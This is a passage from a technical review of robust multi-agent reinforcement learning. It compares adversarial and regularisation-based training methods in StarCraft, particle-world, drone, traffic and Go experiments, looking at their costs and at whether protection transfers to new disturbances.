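| StarCraft, 3 marines | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |
| StarCraft, 5 mixed units | 4.87 ± 0.03 | 6.08 ± 0.64 | 6.05 ± 0.35 | 7.31 ± 0.57 |

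The headline gains of 115% and 117% come from the three-marine battle, where the baseline scores were tiny and, for VDN, the spread between seeds was larger than the score. If these returns use the common StarCraft scale, where a perfect battle scores 20, no team did well. The gains of about 21% in SimpleTag are more convincing, as is the fact that all twelve comparisons favour MARTA. All the comparisons involve faults, so they don't show how much MARTA reduces returns when every agent works.

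Choosing when to trigger faults seems to matter. In SimpleTag, a version of MARTA that triggered faults at random moments did much worse than the one with the trained Switcher. MARTA on top of MADDPG also beat M3DDPG there.

MARTA and EIR-MAPPO did about equally well when one fixed agent was prone to faults, but MARTA did better in all four environments when any agent could fail at any step. This is to be expected, because EIR-MAPPO's agents look for a permanent traitor, and their belief goes out of date when the fault moves to another agent.

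MARTA's test faults came from a preset process with a fixed probability per step. The harder settings changed that process between training and testing, but nobody trained a new adversary to exploit the finished teams. This test, run with three seeds, is the weakest of the four as evidence about worst-case performance, though its faults may be closer to how motors actually break.

### A good score under attack can hide a bad worst case

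Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, describe precisely what such scores leave out. In their model, an unknown but fixed group of agents can secretly replace its part of the team's planned action. The team sees only its plans, the states and the rewards. Sun and Wang split the shortfall from the best achievable worst case into the shortfall under the attack that took place and the gap between that attack and the worst one possible.

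A team cannot learn from data what damage a hidden traitor could do if the traitor never attacks. Suppose the team can follow plan A or plan B, and both earn 1 as long as the traitor cooperates. In one world the traitor could ruin plan A, and in another it could ruin plan B. If it never does either, the two worlds produce identical data. Any rule for choosing between the plans must then pick the vulnerable one at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, even though every observed reward is 1.

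In a simulator, the designer can train a new adversary to try moves that the old one never made, instead of waiting for them to occur. Only Li and colleagues did this, with one hostile agent. Testing every group of one or two hostile members in a team of ten would take 55 adversaries, or 275 training runs with five seeds per adversary. That is laborious but feasible, though it would give only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

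Sun and Wang also show that random behaviour can be essential only if the traitor must act without seeing the team's plan, as with the two channels.

### From StarCraft to a physical swarm

Simulated battles and grid worlds are useful for studying which teammates should cover for which others. The ROMANCE teams learned to wait for a teammate that an attack had drawn away, and to send healthy marines forward so that a dying one could get treatment. A drone team has to make the same kind of decision when one member drifts off its site. Researchers can also repeat these benchmarks thousands of times under identical conditions, which makes them suitable for ranking training methods.

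The simulations leave out most of what makes a broken drone dangerous. Lee and colleagues describe StarCraft units that each receive the relative position and health of every unit within sight range, then pick from a short list of actions, such as moving in one of four directions or attacking a particular enemy. The simulations have no wind, radio delay or falling aircraft. An overridden unit obeys again as soon as the attack ends, whereas a drone that has turned upside down for a second may never recover.

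StarCraft teams also learn to carry on after losing units, even in ordinary training, because units die in most battles. The new difficulty for them is a unit that is alive and misbehaving. Drones that train only in flights without crashes have experienced neither problem. Some StarCraft tasks also give the team a spare unit. Four marines against three is still an even fight after one turns hostile, but three drones with three sites to watch have no spare.

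A designer can therefore learn more from failures in these simulations than from successes. A team that fails when one marine walks the wrong way, even with perfect sensors and simple physics, is unlikely to do better outdoors. A 93% win rate under attack is weak evidence of how often a real swarm would finish its mission, because the rate depends on the map, the number of overridden actions and the enemy's program.

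## What robust training costs, and regularisers proposed as a cheaper substitute

Robust training can lower a team's nominal reward, usually takes more computation than ordinary training, and sometimes fails to produce a working policy. The extra computation is needed only once, before the drones fly, and a designer can usually spot a failed training run before then. But if the nominal reward is lower, the team performs worse on every flight where nothing goes wrong, which may be nearly all of them.

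### Why protection lowers the nominal reward

Teams earn much of their reward from exact coordination, but a policy that has to withstand disturbances must leave a margin for error. In an invented example, two drones film the same target. They earn $10-d$ points when the gap between them is $d$ metres and nothing if they collide, while filming separately earns 4. In still air they fly as close together as they can and earn almost 10. If gusts may move each drone by up to $b$ metres, the planned gap must be slightly more than $2b$, or two opposite gusts could make them collide. Their score in still air then falls to about $10-2b$.

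The loss grows steadily with the budget at first and then jumps. Gusts can also push the drones apart, to a gap of $4b$, so filming together scores $10-4b$ in the worst case. Once $b$ exceeds 1.5 metres, this is less than the 4 points for filming separately, and the minimax solution is for the drones to stop cooperating. The undisturbed score drops from 7 to 4 at that point, and larger budgets do not lower it further.

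The nominal loss of an exact minimax policy is at most the damage that the worst disturbance in the set would do to the ordinary policy. This is because the minimax policy's undisturbed score is at least as high as its worst score, which is at least as high as the ordinary policy's worst score. In the example of the tight and loose plans, this limit was 8 points and the actual loss was 2. A larger uncertainty set raises the limit. Neural networks trained by gradient steps are not exact minimax policies, so their loss can exceed it.

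Performance also depends on how the adversary uses its budget. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained single agents against attacks of constant strength, and each agent did well near that strength but not against much weaker or stronger attacks. Limiting the attacks so that they preserved part of the reward improved scores both with and without a disturbance.

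### When the loss disappears

No policy can outscore the best ordinary policy in the undisturbed environment. If a robust team scores higher there than an ordinarily trained team, either ordinary training stopped short of the best policy or the difference is due to chance. Zhou and Liu's ordinary team, for example, won fewer undisturbed battles than their robust team, so it had room to improve.

Disturbances can help with that improvement. They add exploration by pushing agents into states that their current policies would rarely reach, and they make a network less likely to rely on accidental details of the training data. A fair test would give the ordinary team the same computing time and tuning. The loss can also vanish because the task has slack, as it would for the two drones if the gap between them did not affect the picture.

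### Is M3DDPG too pessimistic for teams?

M3DDPG trains each agent as if all its teammates were hostile. Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, tested it on cooperative navigation and on two tasks with opponents, keep-away and predator-prey. Each task had three versions. In navigation, for instance, there was no wind, wind from the southeast or wind from the northwest, and the agents did not know which version they were in.

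MADDPG trained on randomly drawn versions, while M3DDPG trained on the worst version combined with the worst actions of the other agents. Wang and Wu's method trained separate policies for each version and a network that chose among them using an agent's recent observations. Across 10,000 test episodes per task, M3DDPG had the lowest score in cooperative navigation, both overall and in each wind condition. Wang and Wu attribute this to its assumption that teammates are hostile.

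The experiment cannot isolate the effect of that assumption, because M3DDPG was the only method that also trained for the worst wind. The size of the loss is also unclear, because the paper only charts scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. Wang and Wu conclude that M3DDPG does better in predator-prey, which is more competitive. But they also report that their own agents did better there against M3DDPG than against MADDPG, which seems to contradict that conclusion.

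In Han and colleagues' cooperative navigation test, which had no wind, M3DDPG's undisturbed score was 0.6% worse than MADDPG's. The step size may explain why one study found a clear loss and the other almost none. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), a preprint, reports that large steps stopped M3DDPG from converging in fully cooperative tasks because the critic could no longer evaluate the current state. Its experiments therefore used the largest steps at which the team still learned, 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 in a task where robots gather. M3DDPG seems to reduce undisturbed performance only slightly at small step sizes, where it also offers little protection, and to prevent learning at large ones.

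Other methods' clean scores range from a heavy loss to a large gain.

| Method | Task | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3DDPG | Cooperative navigation, reward | −388.59 | −390.94 |
| R-MADDPG | Keep-away, steps holding the target | about 17 | about 5 |
| Single adversary | StarCraft wins, Yuan and colleagues | 95% | 87% |
| Single adversary | StarCraft wins, Lee and colleagues | 98.7% | 92.5% |
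| ROMANCE | StarCraft wins, Yuan and colleagues | 95% | 96% |
| WALL | StarCraft wins, Lee and colleagues | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Zhou and Liu's method | Battle of 64 against 64, wins | 66% | 100% |

ROMANCE and WALL, the two methods that both limit how often the attacker may strike and vary the attacks, show no average loss in nominal performance. The papers on RMA3C and MARTA report scores for their own methods only under disturbances, so the effect of these methods on nominal performance is unknown.

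### Computing time and failed runs

Minimax methods search for a damaging disturbance at every update, which takes time. Bukharin and colleagues timed 50 episodes of three-agent cooperative navigation. The preprint measured the time per training epoch in a StarCraft battle and in the ten-robot gathering task. ERNIE and MIR3 are the regularisers described below, and ROM-Q is an earlier method that trains against one or more hostile agents.

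| Method | Navigation (seconds) | StarCraft (seconds) | Gathering (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 1.127 | 0.28 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| MIR3 | not tested | 0.31 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.04 |
| ERNIE | 1.829 | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 1.57 ± 0.12 |
| M3DDPG | 3.250 | 0.41 ± 0.12 | 2.16 ± 0.29 |
| ROM-Q | not tested | 0.42 ± 0.15 | 2.43 ± 0.29 |
| ROMAX | not tested | 0.48 ± 0.14 | 2.82 ± 0.40 |

M3DDPG took about three times as long to train as MADDPG in navigation and three and a half times as long in the gathering task. The differences in StarCraft were within the reported spread. ROMAX took 4.6 times as long as MADDPG in the gathering task, but only 1.08 times as long in the original ROMAX experiments. The number of agents may explain part of the gap between the two ROMAX figures, since each of the ten robots needs its own search.

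These times exclude tuning. Trying three step sizes for M3DDPG takes three full training runs, and training fresh adversaries to compare the results adds more time. Some of the search may be avoidable. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) estimates a single agent's worst case from missions already recorded during ordinary training, without additional missions or networks. Its method trained faster than the other robust methods in the comparison.

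Lee and Lee note that unregulated adversaries often cause training runs to fail for single controllers, which wastes all the time spent on those runs. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose interests partly conflict, provides some evidence for teams. In one of its environments, M3DDPG, MADDPG and the related method MATD3 diverged in every run when the agents' rewards included one another's payoffs, but mostly converged when each agent pursued only its own reward. Minimax training cannot be the whole cause, because MADDPG has no adversary.

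M3DDPG also produced invalid numbers in some runs in five more environments. The benchmark's designers suspect it is close to a stability limit but do not claim to know why. They leave failed runs out of the rankings, so anyone who looks only at the rankings will underestimate how often M3DDPG's training fails.

### ERNIE: a penalty on sudden changes in behaviour

Instead of training the team through attacked missions, ERNIE adds a penalty to ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues based it on their smoothness bound, and it penalises a policy for reacting strongly to a small change in what it observes. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and an observation $o$, the penalty is

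$$R(o;\theta)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,\pi_\theta(o)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

ERNIE still contains a small minimax problem, since the program has to find the worst $\delta$ by gradient steps. Its adversary only tries to change the agent's output, however, and it doesn't need to know whether the change would lower the reward. Bukharin and colleagues found this training unstable when the policy and the perturbation took turns as equals. They therefore made the policy the leader and the perturbation the follower. If $\delta^K(\theta)$ is the perturbation after $K$ search steps, the policy's update uses

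$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}.$$

The ordinary update has only the first term, which treats the perturbation as fixed. The second term accounts for how the perturbation found by the search would change if the policy changed. It matters because a few gradient steps do not reach the exact maximum, where this term would normally vanish. Computing it takes two more backward passes through the network.

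A variant called ERNIE-A protects against misbehaving teammates. It penalises the critic if its estimate changes sharply when up to $K$ agents switch actions, and it finds the damaging switches one agent at a time. In experiments where an adversary altered a random agent's actions 3% or 5% of the time, training with $K = 1$ was enough to help.

#### Traffic lights and particle worlds

The main experiments trained four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid to reduce delays. The table gives the rewards when ERNIE was added to COMA, a standard actor-critic method for teams. Standard deviations were between 3 and 9 points.

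| Training | Undisturbed | Light noise | Heavy noise | Faster cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | −93.97 | −108.05 | −113.24 | −108.45 |
| ERNIE without a leader | −83.07 | −84.66 | −101.37 | −91.69 |
| ERNIE | −78.39 | −86.37 | −102.45 | −91.73 |

ERNIE scored higher in every condition, but it already led by 15.6 points without a disturbance. Its lead grew to 21.7 points under light noise, was about the same with faster cars (16.7), and shrank to 10.8 under heavy noise. Much of its advantage under disturbances therefore comes from better performance in general. The leader-follower form raised the undisturbed score but not the scores under disturbances.

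The clean gain probably arose because COMA had not finished learning. Each agent trained for only five episodes of 3,000 steps, about four hours of simulated traffic. In a separate comparison of ten runs per method under changed speeds and noise, the best runs of all the methods were equally good, and ERNIE mainly improved the bad ones. ERNIE seems to make training more reliable, but these results do not show that a well-trained team could use it without losing clean performance.

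Bukharin and colleagues also copied the trained traffic-light policies to larger grids, where ERNIE's benefit evidently depended on the base algorithm. With QCOMBO, another team-learning method, ERNIE raised the reward from −401.64 to −217.21 on a four-by-four grid and from −320.66 to −152.60 on a six-by-six grid. With COMA, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, scoring −394.14 against −384.17 on the four-by-four grid and −337.25 against −330.55 on the six-by-six grid.

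In the particle world, ERNIE did at least as well as MADDPG at every level of observation noise in cooperative navigation, predator-prey, tag and cooperative communication. The paper plots the rewards but does not give their values. It also reports that networks with 128 or 256 units per layer were more robust in strongly disturbed environments than networks with 32 or 64, so some of the protection may require a larger network.

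### MIR3: limiting how much actions depend on history

MIR3, from the group behind EIR-MAPPO, trains without any adversary. Its designers argue that agents fail under attack because they rely too heavily on what their teammates do. The method therefore penalises mutual information, $I(h;a)$, which measures how much knowing an agent's history $h$ improves a prediction of its action $a$. It is zero for a drone that always flies south, and $\ln 2\approx0.69$ for one that always takes whichever of two equally likely sites its teammate has left free.

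Training uses the modified reward

$$r-\lambda\,I(\mathbf{h};\mathbf{a})$$

with any ordinary team algorithm. An additional network estimates an upper bound on the mutual information, because the exact value is impractical to compute.

In the journal version, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues speed this up by replacing the agents' histories with the global state. They state that the result is still an upper bound, but it is a lower bound, because the agents' actions depend on the state only through their histories and so cannot carry more information about the state than about the histories. The shortcut may work well in practice, but it can underestimate the quantity in the proof.

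#### How the lower bound works

The objective $J(\pi)$ adds the team's clean return to its worst-case return averaged over possible sets of hostile agents. Both parts also include a bonus for random behaviour. The derivation then has three steps:

1. It assumes that the team chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value, and that the adversary uses $e^{-Q}$. The logarithms of the two probabilities then add up to a constant, which makes it possible to replace the adversary's policy with the team's.
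2. It assumes that, averaged over all attacks, every history is equally likely. This is called uniform coverage.
3. It combines the remaining terms into the mutual information.

The result is

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t-\lambda I(\mathbf{h}_t;\mathbf{a}_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation covers missions without an attack.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that uniform coverage may not hold and that their own tests with one or two adversaries violate it. In the preprint, they also say that the bound can be loose. The constant in the first step is also doubtful because it depends on the values of all the available actions, which change from one situation to the next.

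A more basic weakness is that the derivation drops the rewards earned under attack. This is valid if rewards are never negative, but it leaves a bound that contains only clean rewards. In the crate example, the plan of always working together earns 100 points with a sound partner but 0 with a hostile one. Its actions never vary, so the mutual information is zero, and the bound guarantees that the clean and attacked returns add up to at least 100, but guarantees nothing under attack. MIR3's "provable" robustness is therefore not a guaranteed minimum return, which exact minimax does provide, and the case for the method depends on its experiments.

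#### Results in simulation

Li and colleagues tested MIR3 in six StarCraft battles, with MADDPG and QMIX as base algorithms. They attacked each frozen team with fresh adversaries, as in the tests of EIR-MAPPO. MIR3 withstood these attacks better than M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q in all six battles with both base algorithms. It also did best when two team members were hostile. Without attacks, it performed as well as ordinary training or slightly better. The paper presents the StarCraft scores as bar charts, so the size of these differences is hard to judge.

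In recordings, MIR3 marines kept concentrating their fire on one enemy while a hostile teammate wandered off. MADDPG marines again followed the hostile teammate, and those trained with the other robust methods mostly stayed put but stopped coordinating their fire. In the larger battle of nine marines against eight, even the MIR3 team sometimes failed to attack the same enemy.

Li and colleagues also ran tests on simulated quadrotors, with MAPPO as the base algorithm. MIR3 did better than EIR-MAPPO against one or two hostile members, without losing clean performance. In the simulated gathering task, robots trained with MADDPG waited for a hostile robot that never came. Those trained with MIR3 chased it, although they had never met an adversary in training.

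The competing methods were weak versions of worst-case training. M3DDPG used the small steps described above, and ERNIE took a single search step. The preprint shows that the competing methods did well against the adversaries they had trained with but failed against new ones. MIR3 therefore beat weak approximations of minimax training, but the results do not show that it would beat minimax training with a thorough search.

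### Did the robustness come free?

MIR3 needed between 3% and 55% more training time than its base algorithm, with the largest increase in the battle with nine marines. The fastest competing method needed 21% to 149% more time than MIR3. These figures don't include the time spent choosing $\lambda$.

Li and colleagues varied the penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in the battle of four marines against three. Up to $5\times10^{-4}$, the penalty improved the score under attack and slightly raised the clean score. Above that value, which they chose for this battle, both scores collapsed because the marines could no longer use what they observed. The preprint lists $10^{-4}$ for QMIX and $5\times10^{-5}$ for the gathering task, so the chosen weight varied tenfold. A designer who picks the weight by testing teams under attack still needs adversaries, though not during training.

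The StarCraft battles also suit the method. A single hostile marine made the original battles unwinnable, so the researchers gave the team additional units. The extra units let the team ignore a traitor and carry on. Without them, the team would have to react to make up for the lost member, which the penalty discourages.

The loss is easy to calculate when reacting to a teammate is the whole task. Suppose one drone flies to either of two sites with equal probability, and its partner earns 1 for covering the other site and 0 otherwise. The policy with the highest penalised reward covers the right site with probability

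$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

The partner is right 98% of the time for $\lambda=0.25$, 88% for $\lambda=0.5$ and 73% for $\lambda=1$. A partner that ignored its teammate would be right half the time. These weights are relative to a reward of 1 and are not comparable with those in StarCraft, but in both settings a light penalty barely lowers the reward, while a heavy one destroys the coordination that earns it.

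The penalty is much smaller for rare reactions. If a teammate fails on one mission in a hundred, switching plans whenever that happens adds at most 0.056 to the mutual information, compared with 0.69 for constant coordination, so the penalty would hardly discourage such an emergency response. However, MIR3's training contains no failures, so the drones have no occasion to learn one. The robots that chased the runaway happened not to need a new response, because moving towards the others was already their task. The preprint concedes that explicit minimax training may work better when a team faces only one or a few kinds of threat, as it does when a designer can list the likely failures.

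## Does protection carry over to disturbances not trained on?

A designer who lists the likely failures will probably miss some. The worst-case guarantee covers only the dynamics in the uncertainty set, and the bound loosens quickly just outside it, so researchers mostly have to test whether training against one disturbance helps with another. Experiments so far show some transfer between similar disturbances and much less between dissimilar ones. They also show that a new adversary can often defeat a defence that had seemed complete.

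### Thirteen disturbances, 82,620 evaluations

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2025 by the group behind EIR-MAPPO and MIR3, is the largest study of the question. It uses 18 simulated tasks: six in which two robotic hands manipulate objects, six in which quadrotors fly in swarms, three involving traffic, and three in which up to 38 agents regulate the voltage of a power grid. The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for agents with different roles. Starting from default settings, they varied one of 15 training choices at a time, such as learning rate or network size, which gave 34 configurations.

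They froze the trained teams and tested them in 27 settings with five random seeds, for a total of $5\times27\times18\times34=82{,}620$. One setting had no disturbance, and in 13 others they measured the team's return under a disturbance.

| Modality | Disturbances | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise, greedy attack, learned attack | 0.1 for all agents or 0.2 for one |
| Actions | Random, greedy or learned policy takes over | Probability 0.1 for all agents or 0.2 for one |
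| Environment | Changed parameters, such as the size of obstacles | Worst of 50 random draws |

The appendix gives one exception to these budgets: when a learned policy takes over a single agent, it does so at every step.

The remaining 13 settings measured recovery, which the paper calls resilience. In these settings, the team starts in the state a disturbance left it in and continues without further interference. A team can recover well but tolerate ongoing disturbances poorly, or the reverse. In one task, two quadrotors found their goals again after an attack ended, but drifted away from them while small observation errors continued. In another, the quadrotors coped with more and larger obstacles but overshot the goal when they started close to it.

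The researchers calculated a correlation across policies for every pair of disturbances. A high correlation means that policies that do well under one disturbance also tend to do well under the other. Correlations were lower between modalities than within them. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance, gave $F(2,153)=9.53$ for robustness and $14.51$ for resilience (both $p<0.001$). Correlations between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents also differed from the rest ($F(1,142)=4.36$ and $7.00$, both $p<0.05$).

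These tests may overstate how certain the results are. Thirteen disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs, but the figures imply 156 correlations in the first analysis and 144 in the second. If every correlation was counted twice, the corrected values for modality are about 4.7 and 7.1, which are still significant at the 5% level. The values for one agent versus all agents drop to about 2.1 and 3.5, which are not significant, so the difference between modalities is the better supported finding.

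The paper also overstates its findings by calling disturbances in different modalities "uncorrelated", because its tests show only that some correlations are lower than others. At a correlation of 0.5, a policy that scores one standard deviation above the mean under one disturbance will still, on average, score half a standard deviation above the mean under the other.

A larger limitation is that most of the 34 configurations involved no robust training. The correlations therefore show whether ordinary policies that happen to tolerate false observations also tolerate bad actions. They don't show whether training against false observations protects against bad actions, which is what a designer would want to know. The paper defines robustness as an average over disturbances, and it reports a worst case only for the environment tests. Some environment parameters, such as the penalty for a collision,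 change how the simulator scores a flight without changing the flight. A frozen policy cannot respond to these changes, which may have weakened the correlations between the environment tests and the other modalities.

### Clean scores and tuning

Under mild disturbances, the teams with the best clean scores also had the best disturbed scores. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage. The paper reports $r=0.85$ for robustness and $r=0.76$ for resilience, but these figures measure how regularly the link weakened, not the correlation between clean and disturbed scores. For changes in the environment, that correlation was above 0.88. The link may weaken because a mildly disturbed team can still carry out its normal plan, so its score depends on the quality of the plan. A severe disturbance would make the plan impossible, and the score would then depend on behaviour that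 ordinary training never tested.

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one training choice had a stronger effect than switching to another algorithm. Letting the critic learn faster than the actor generally helped, as did using Leaky ReLU, a variant of the ReLU unit that passes on a little of a negative input. Three popular choices generally hurt: sharing one network among all agents, and using GAE and PopArt, two techniques for steadying the learning signal. Sharing a network did help in the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike.

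The best combination of settings for each task raised clean scores by 52.60%, disturbed scores by 34.78% and recovery by 60.34%. With ERNIE, which penalises sudden changes in behaviour, the same settings brought gains of 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%. Gains this large cast some doubt on any comparison in which a robust method beats an untuned baseline.

These results are not evidence of transfer, because the researchers selected the settings by their scores on the same 13 disturbances. They also recommend early stopping, which keeps the snapshot of the network with the highest combined score for clean performance, robustness and recovery. Early stopping raised robustness scores by 13.62%, and clean performance and recovery scores by less than 3%. It is unknown how these teams would handle a disturbance outside the 13.

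### Attacking observations and actions together

A more direct test is to attack a robustly trained team in a way its training left out. *SAJA* first falsifies what some agents see, using 20 gradient steps, and then shifts the actions they choose in response. The budgets are small, 0.02 for observations and 0.05 for actions. The targets were predators in the particle world. The three defences tested were PAAD and ATLA, which train against false observations, and M3DDPG. The table shows how much reward each team of three lost when the attack hit all its members.

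| Team | Observation attack | Action attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, no defence | 2.1% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| PAAD | 3.3% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| ATLA | 2.1% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| M3DDPG | none | 5.0% | 6.6% |

No defence reduced the loss from the combined attack, and teams with either observation defence lost more to the action attack than to the observation attack. *SAJA* suggests that better-trained networks give the attacker more accurate gradients to exploit, but the differences are small enough to be noise. Rewards varied by about 70 points between episodes, and each average covers 2,500 episodes, so each average is uncertain by roughly 1%. Comparing two losses roughly doubles that uncertainty, because each loss is itself a difference between two averages. In teams of six, the defended teams lost 1.8% to 4.8% and the undefended team lost 1.3% to 4.8%.

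M3DDPG's 5% loss came from an attack in the modality it was trained against. But the attack's budget was 50 times M3DDPG's training step, so the attack was far outside the range covered in training.

### Go programs and fresh adversaries

The clearest results come from Go, a two-player game without teammates. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Earlier research had found a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a ring-shaped group of its stones. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

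Tseng and colleagues studied three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-written cyclic positions to a small share of the training games. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that adversary. In the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained adversaries against frozen copies of the resulting programs. "Visits" in the table measure how much the defending program searches before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 or more visits.

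| Defence | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
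| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The added positions cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, but further training of that adversary raised it to as much as 92%, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. The nine-round program beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds almost every time. However, *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries.

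Most of the successful attacks were still cyclic and differed only in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Human players find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. The program had evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring dangerous.

Studies of other games report similar results in less detail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PATROL, a defence based on game theory, collapsed in a StarCraft II battle when the attackers retrained and their number changed. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker that removes some of an agent's available actions. The attack lowered an undefended agent's score by 2.45 points. It lowered the score by 1.82 points after training with randomly dropped actions, and by 2.64 points after training with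 a collection of fixed random removals.

### Why protection fails to transfer

Often the new disturbance lies outside the uncertainty set. Suppose a drone receives a neighbour's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and its training allowed errors of up to 0.1. When the neighbour is at 0.8, the drone has trained on readings between 0.7 and 0.9. If a jammer blocks the radio and the software records the missing position as 0, the error is 0.8, eight times the maximum allowed in training.

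Raising the budget to 0.8 would cover this case, but it would also allow any reading from 0 to 1 for that neighbour. The reported position would then be unreliable, so minimax training would teach the drone to ignore it even when the radio works. A better set allows only two possibilities, the correct reading (give or take 0.1) and a missing one, preferably with a flag to tell them apart.

In Go, by contrast, no attack lies outside the set, because every adversary makes legal moves and an exact minimax player would have prepared for all of them. Defences fail there because the search for the worst case is local and can stop too early. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the program it was training to beat, which would have made the defence appear to work. The final adversary later defeated the programs from all nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the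 three weak adversaries had got stuck and that their opponents had never been especially robust.

A team trained against one adversary, even a strong one, may learn to defend only against that adversary's style of attack. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) tested teams against their own training adversaries and those from other training methods, in a StarCraft battle of five units a side. Each adversary controlled one member of the team, and all had the same powers, so they differed only in how they used them. A team trained with Generalised Maxmin won 64% of its battles against its own adversary, but 4% against the one from EIR-MAPPO's training and 1% against the one from population training. The population-trained team won 58% against its own adversary and 17% against EIR-MAPPO's.

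Disturbances in different modalities also make different demands on a policy, and the demands can conflict. Take a drone that tries to hover over a point. Each second it corrects a fraction $k$ of the displacement it sees, so its displacement $x$ changes according to

$$x' = (1-k)\,x - k\,e + w,$$

where $e$ is the error in its position reading and $w$ is a push from the wind. If both vary randomly from second to second with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the typical displacement is as follows.

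| Correction | Reading errors only | Wind only |
|---|---|---|
| Full, $k=1$ | 1 m | 1 m |
| Gentle, $k=0.2$ | 0.33 m | 1.67 m |

Gentle corrections smooth out noisy readings but let the wind carry the drone away. A designer who trained only against noisy readings would choose a small $k$, which would make the drone worse in wind. The gentle setting doesn't help against every false reading, because a constant error of 1 metre eventually displaces the drone by 1 metre at either setting.

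The 13-disturbance study found a difference of this kind between algorithms. MADDPG teams withstood disturbed actions better, while MAPPO and HAPPO teams withstood disturbed observations better. The researchers attribute MADDPG's result to the noise it adds to its own actions throughout training, through which it learns to cope with faulty actions. M3DDPG's poor performance against false observations in cooperative navigation fits this pattern.

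Finally, real disturbances tend to hit several agents at once and to last. If three radios each fail 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three are out together 0.0125% of the time. If a jammer that affects the whole area causes the failures, all three are out together 5% of the time, which is 400 times as often. An exact minimax adversary that may disturb every agent at every step would cover this case. Many training methods cover less, because they disturb one agent at a time or draw new noise at each step.

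Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams against a lasting disturbance of this sort. Their attack splits a StarCraft team into two groups that cannot see each other and also overrides some actions. Averaged over six maps, ordinary QMIX won 6% of its battles under this attack, and teams trained with random noise in one agent's observations at a time won 5%. Training with independent noise evidently did not help, although the result does not isolate the effect of losing sight of teammates, because the attack also changes actions.

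### Where protection does carry over

The same experiments provide the best evidence that protection can transfer. Lee and colleagues, who developed WALL, compared nine training methods on those six maps. The table gives average win rates for five of the methods. "Gradient noise" is a one-step attack on one agent's observations, while the evolved and Wolfpack attacks override actions. In the last column, the team starts with one unit missing.

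| Training | No attack | Gradient noise | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack | Split team | One missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97% | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| Gradient noise | 97% | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% | 33% |
| ROMANCE | 98% | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| WALL | 98% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| IBAL | 99% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

WALL trains only against overridden actions, yet it raised the win rate under false observations from 74% to 89%. Training on false observations raised the win rate under Wolfpack from 40% to 61%, but added only 3 points against the evolved attackers. Training on one type of disturbance thus helped against the other, as it did in EIR-MAPPO's own transfer tests, probably in both cases because false observations do harm through the actions they cause.

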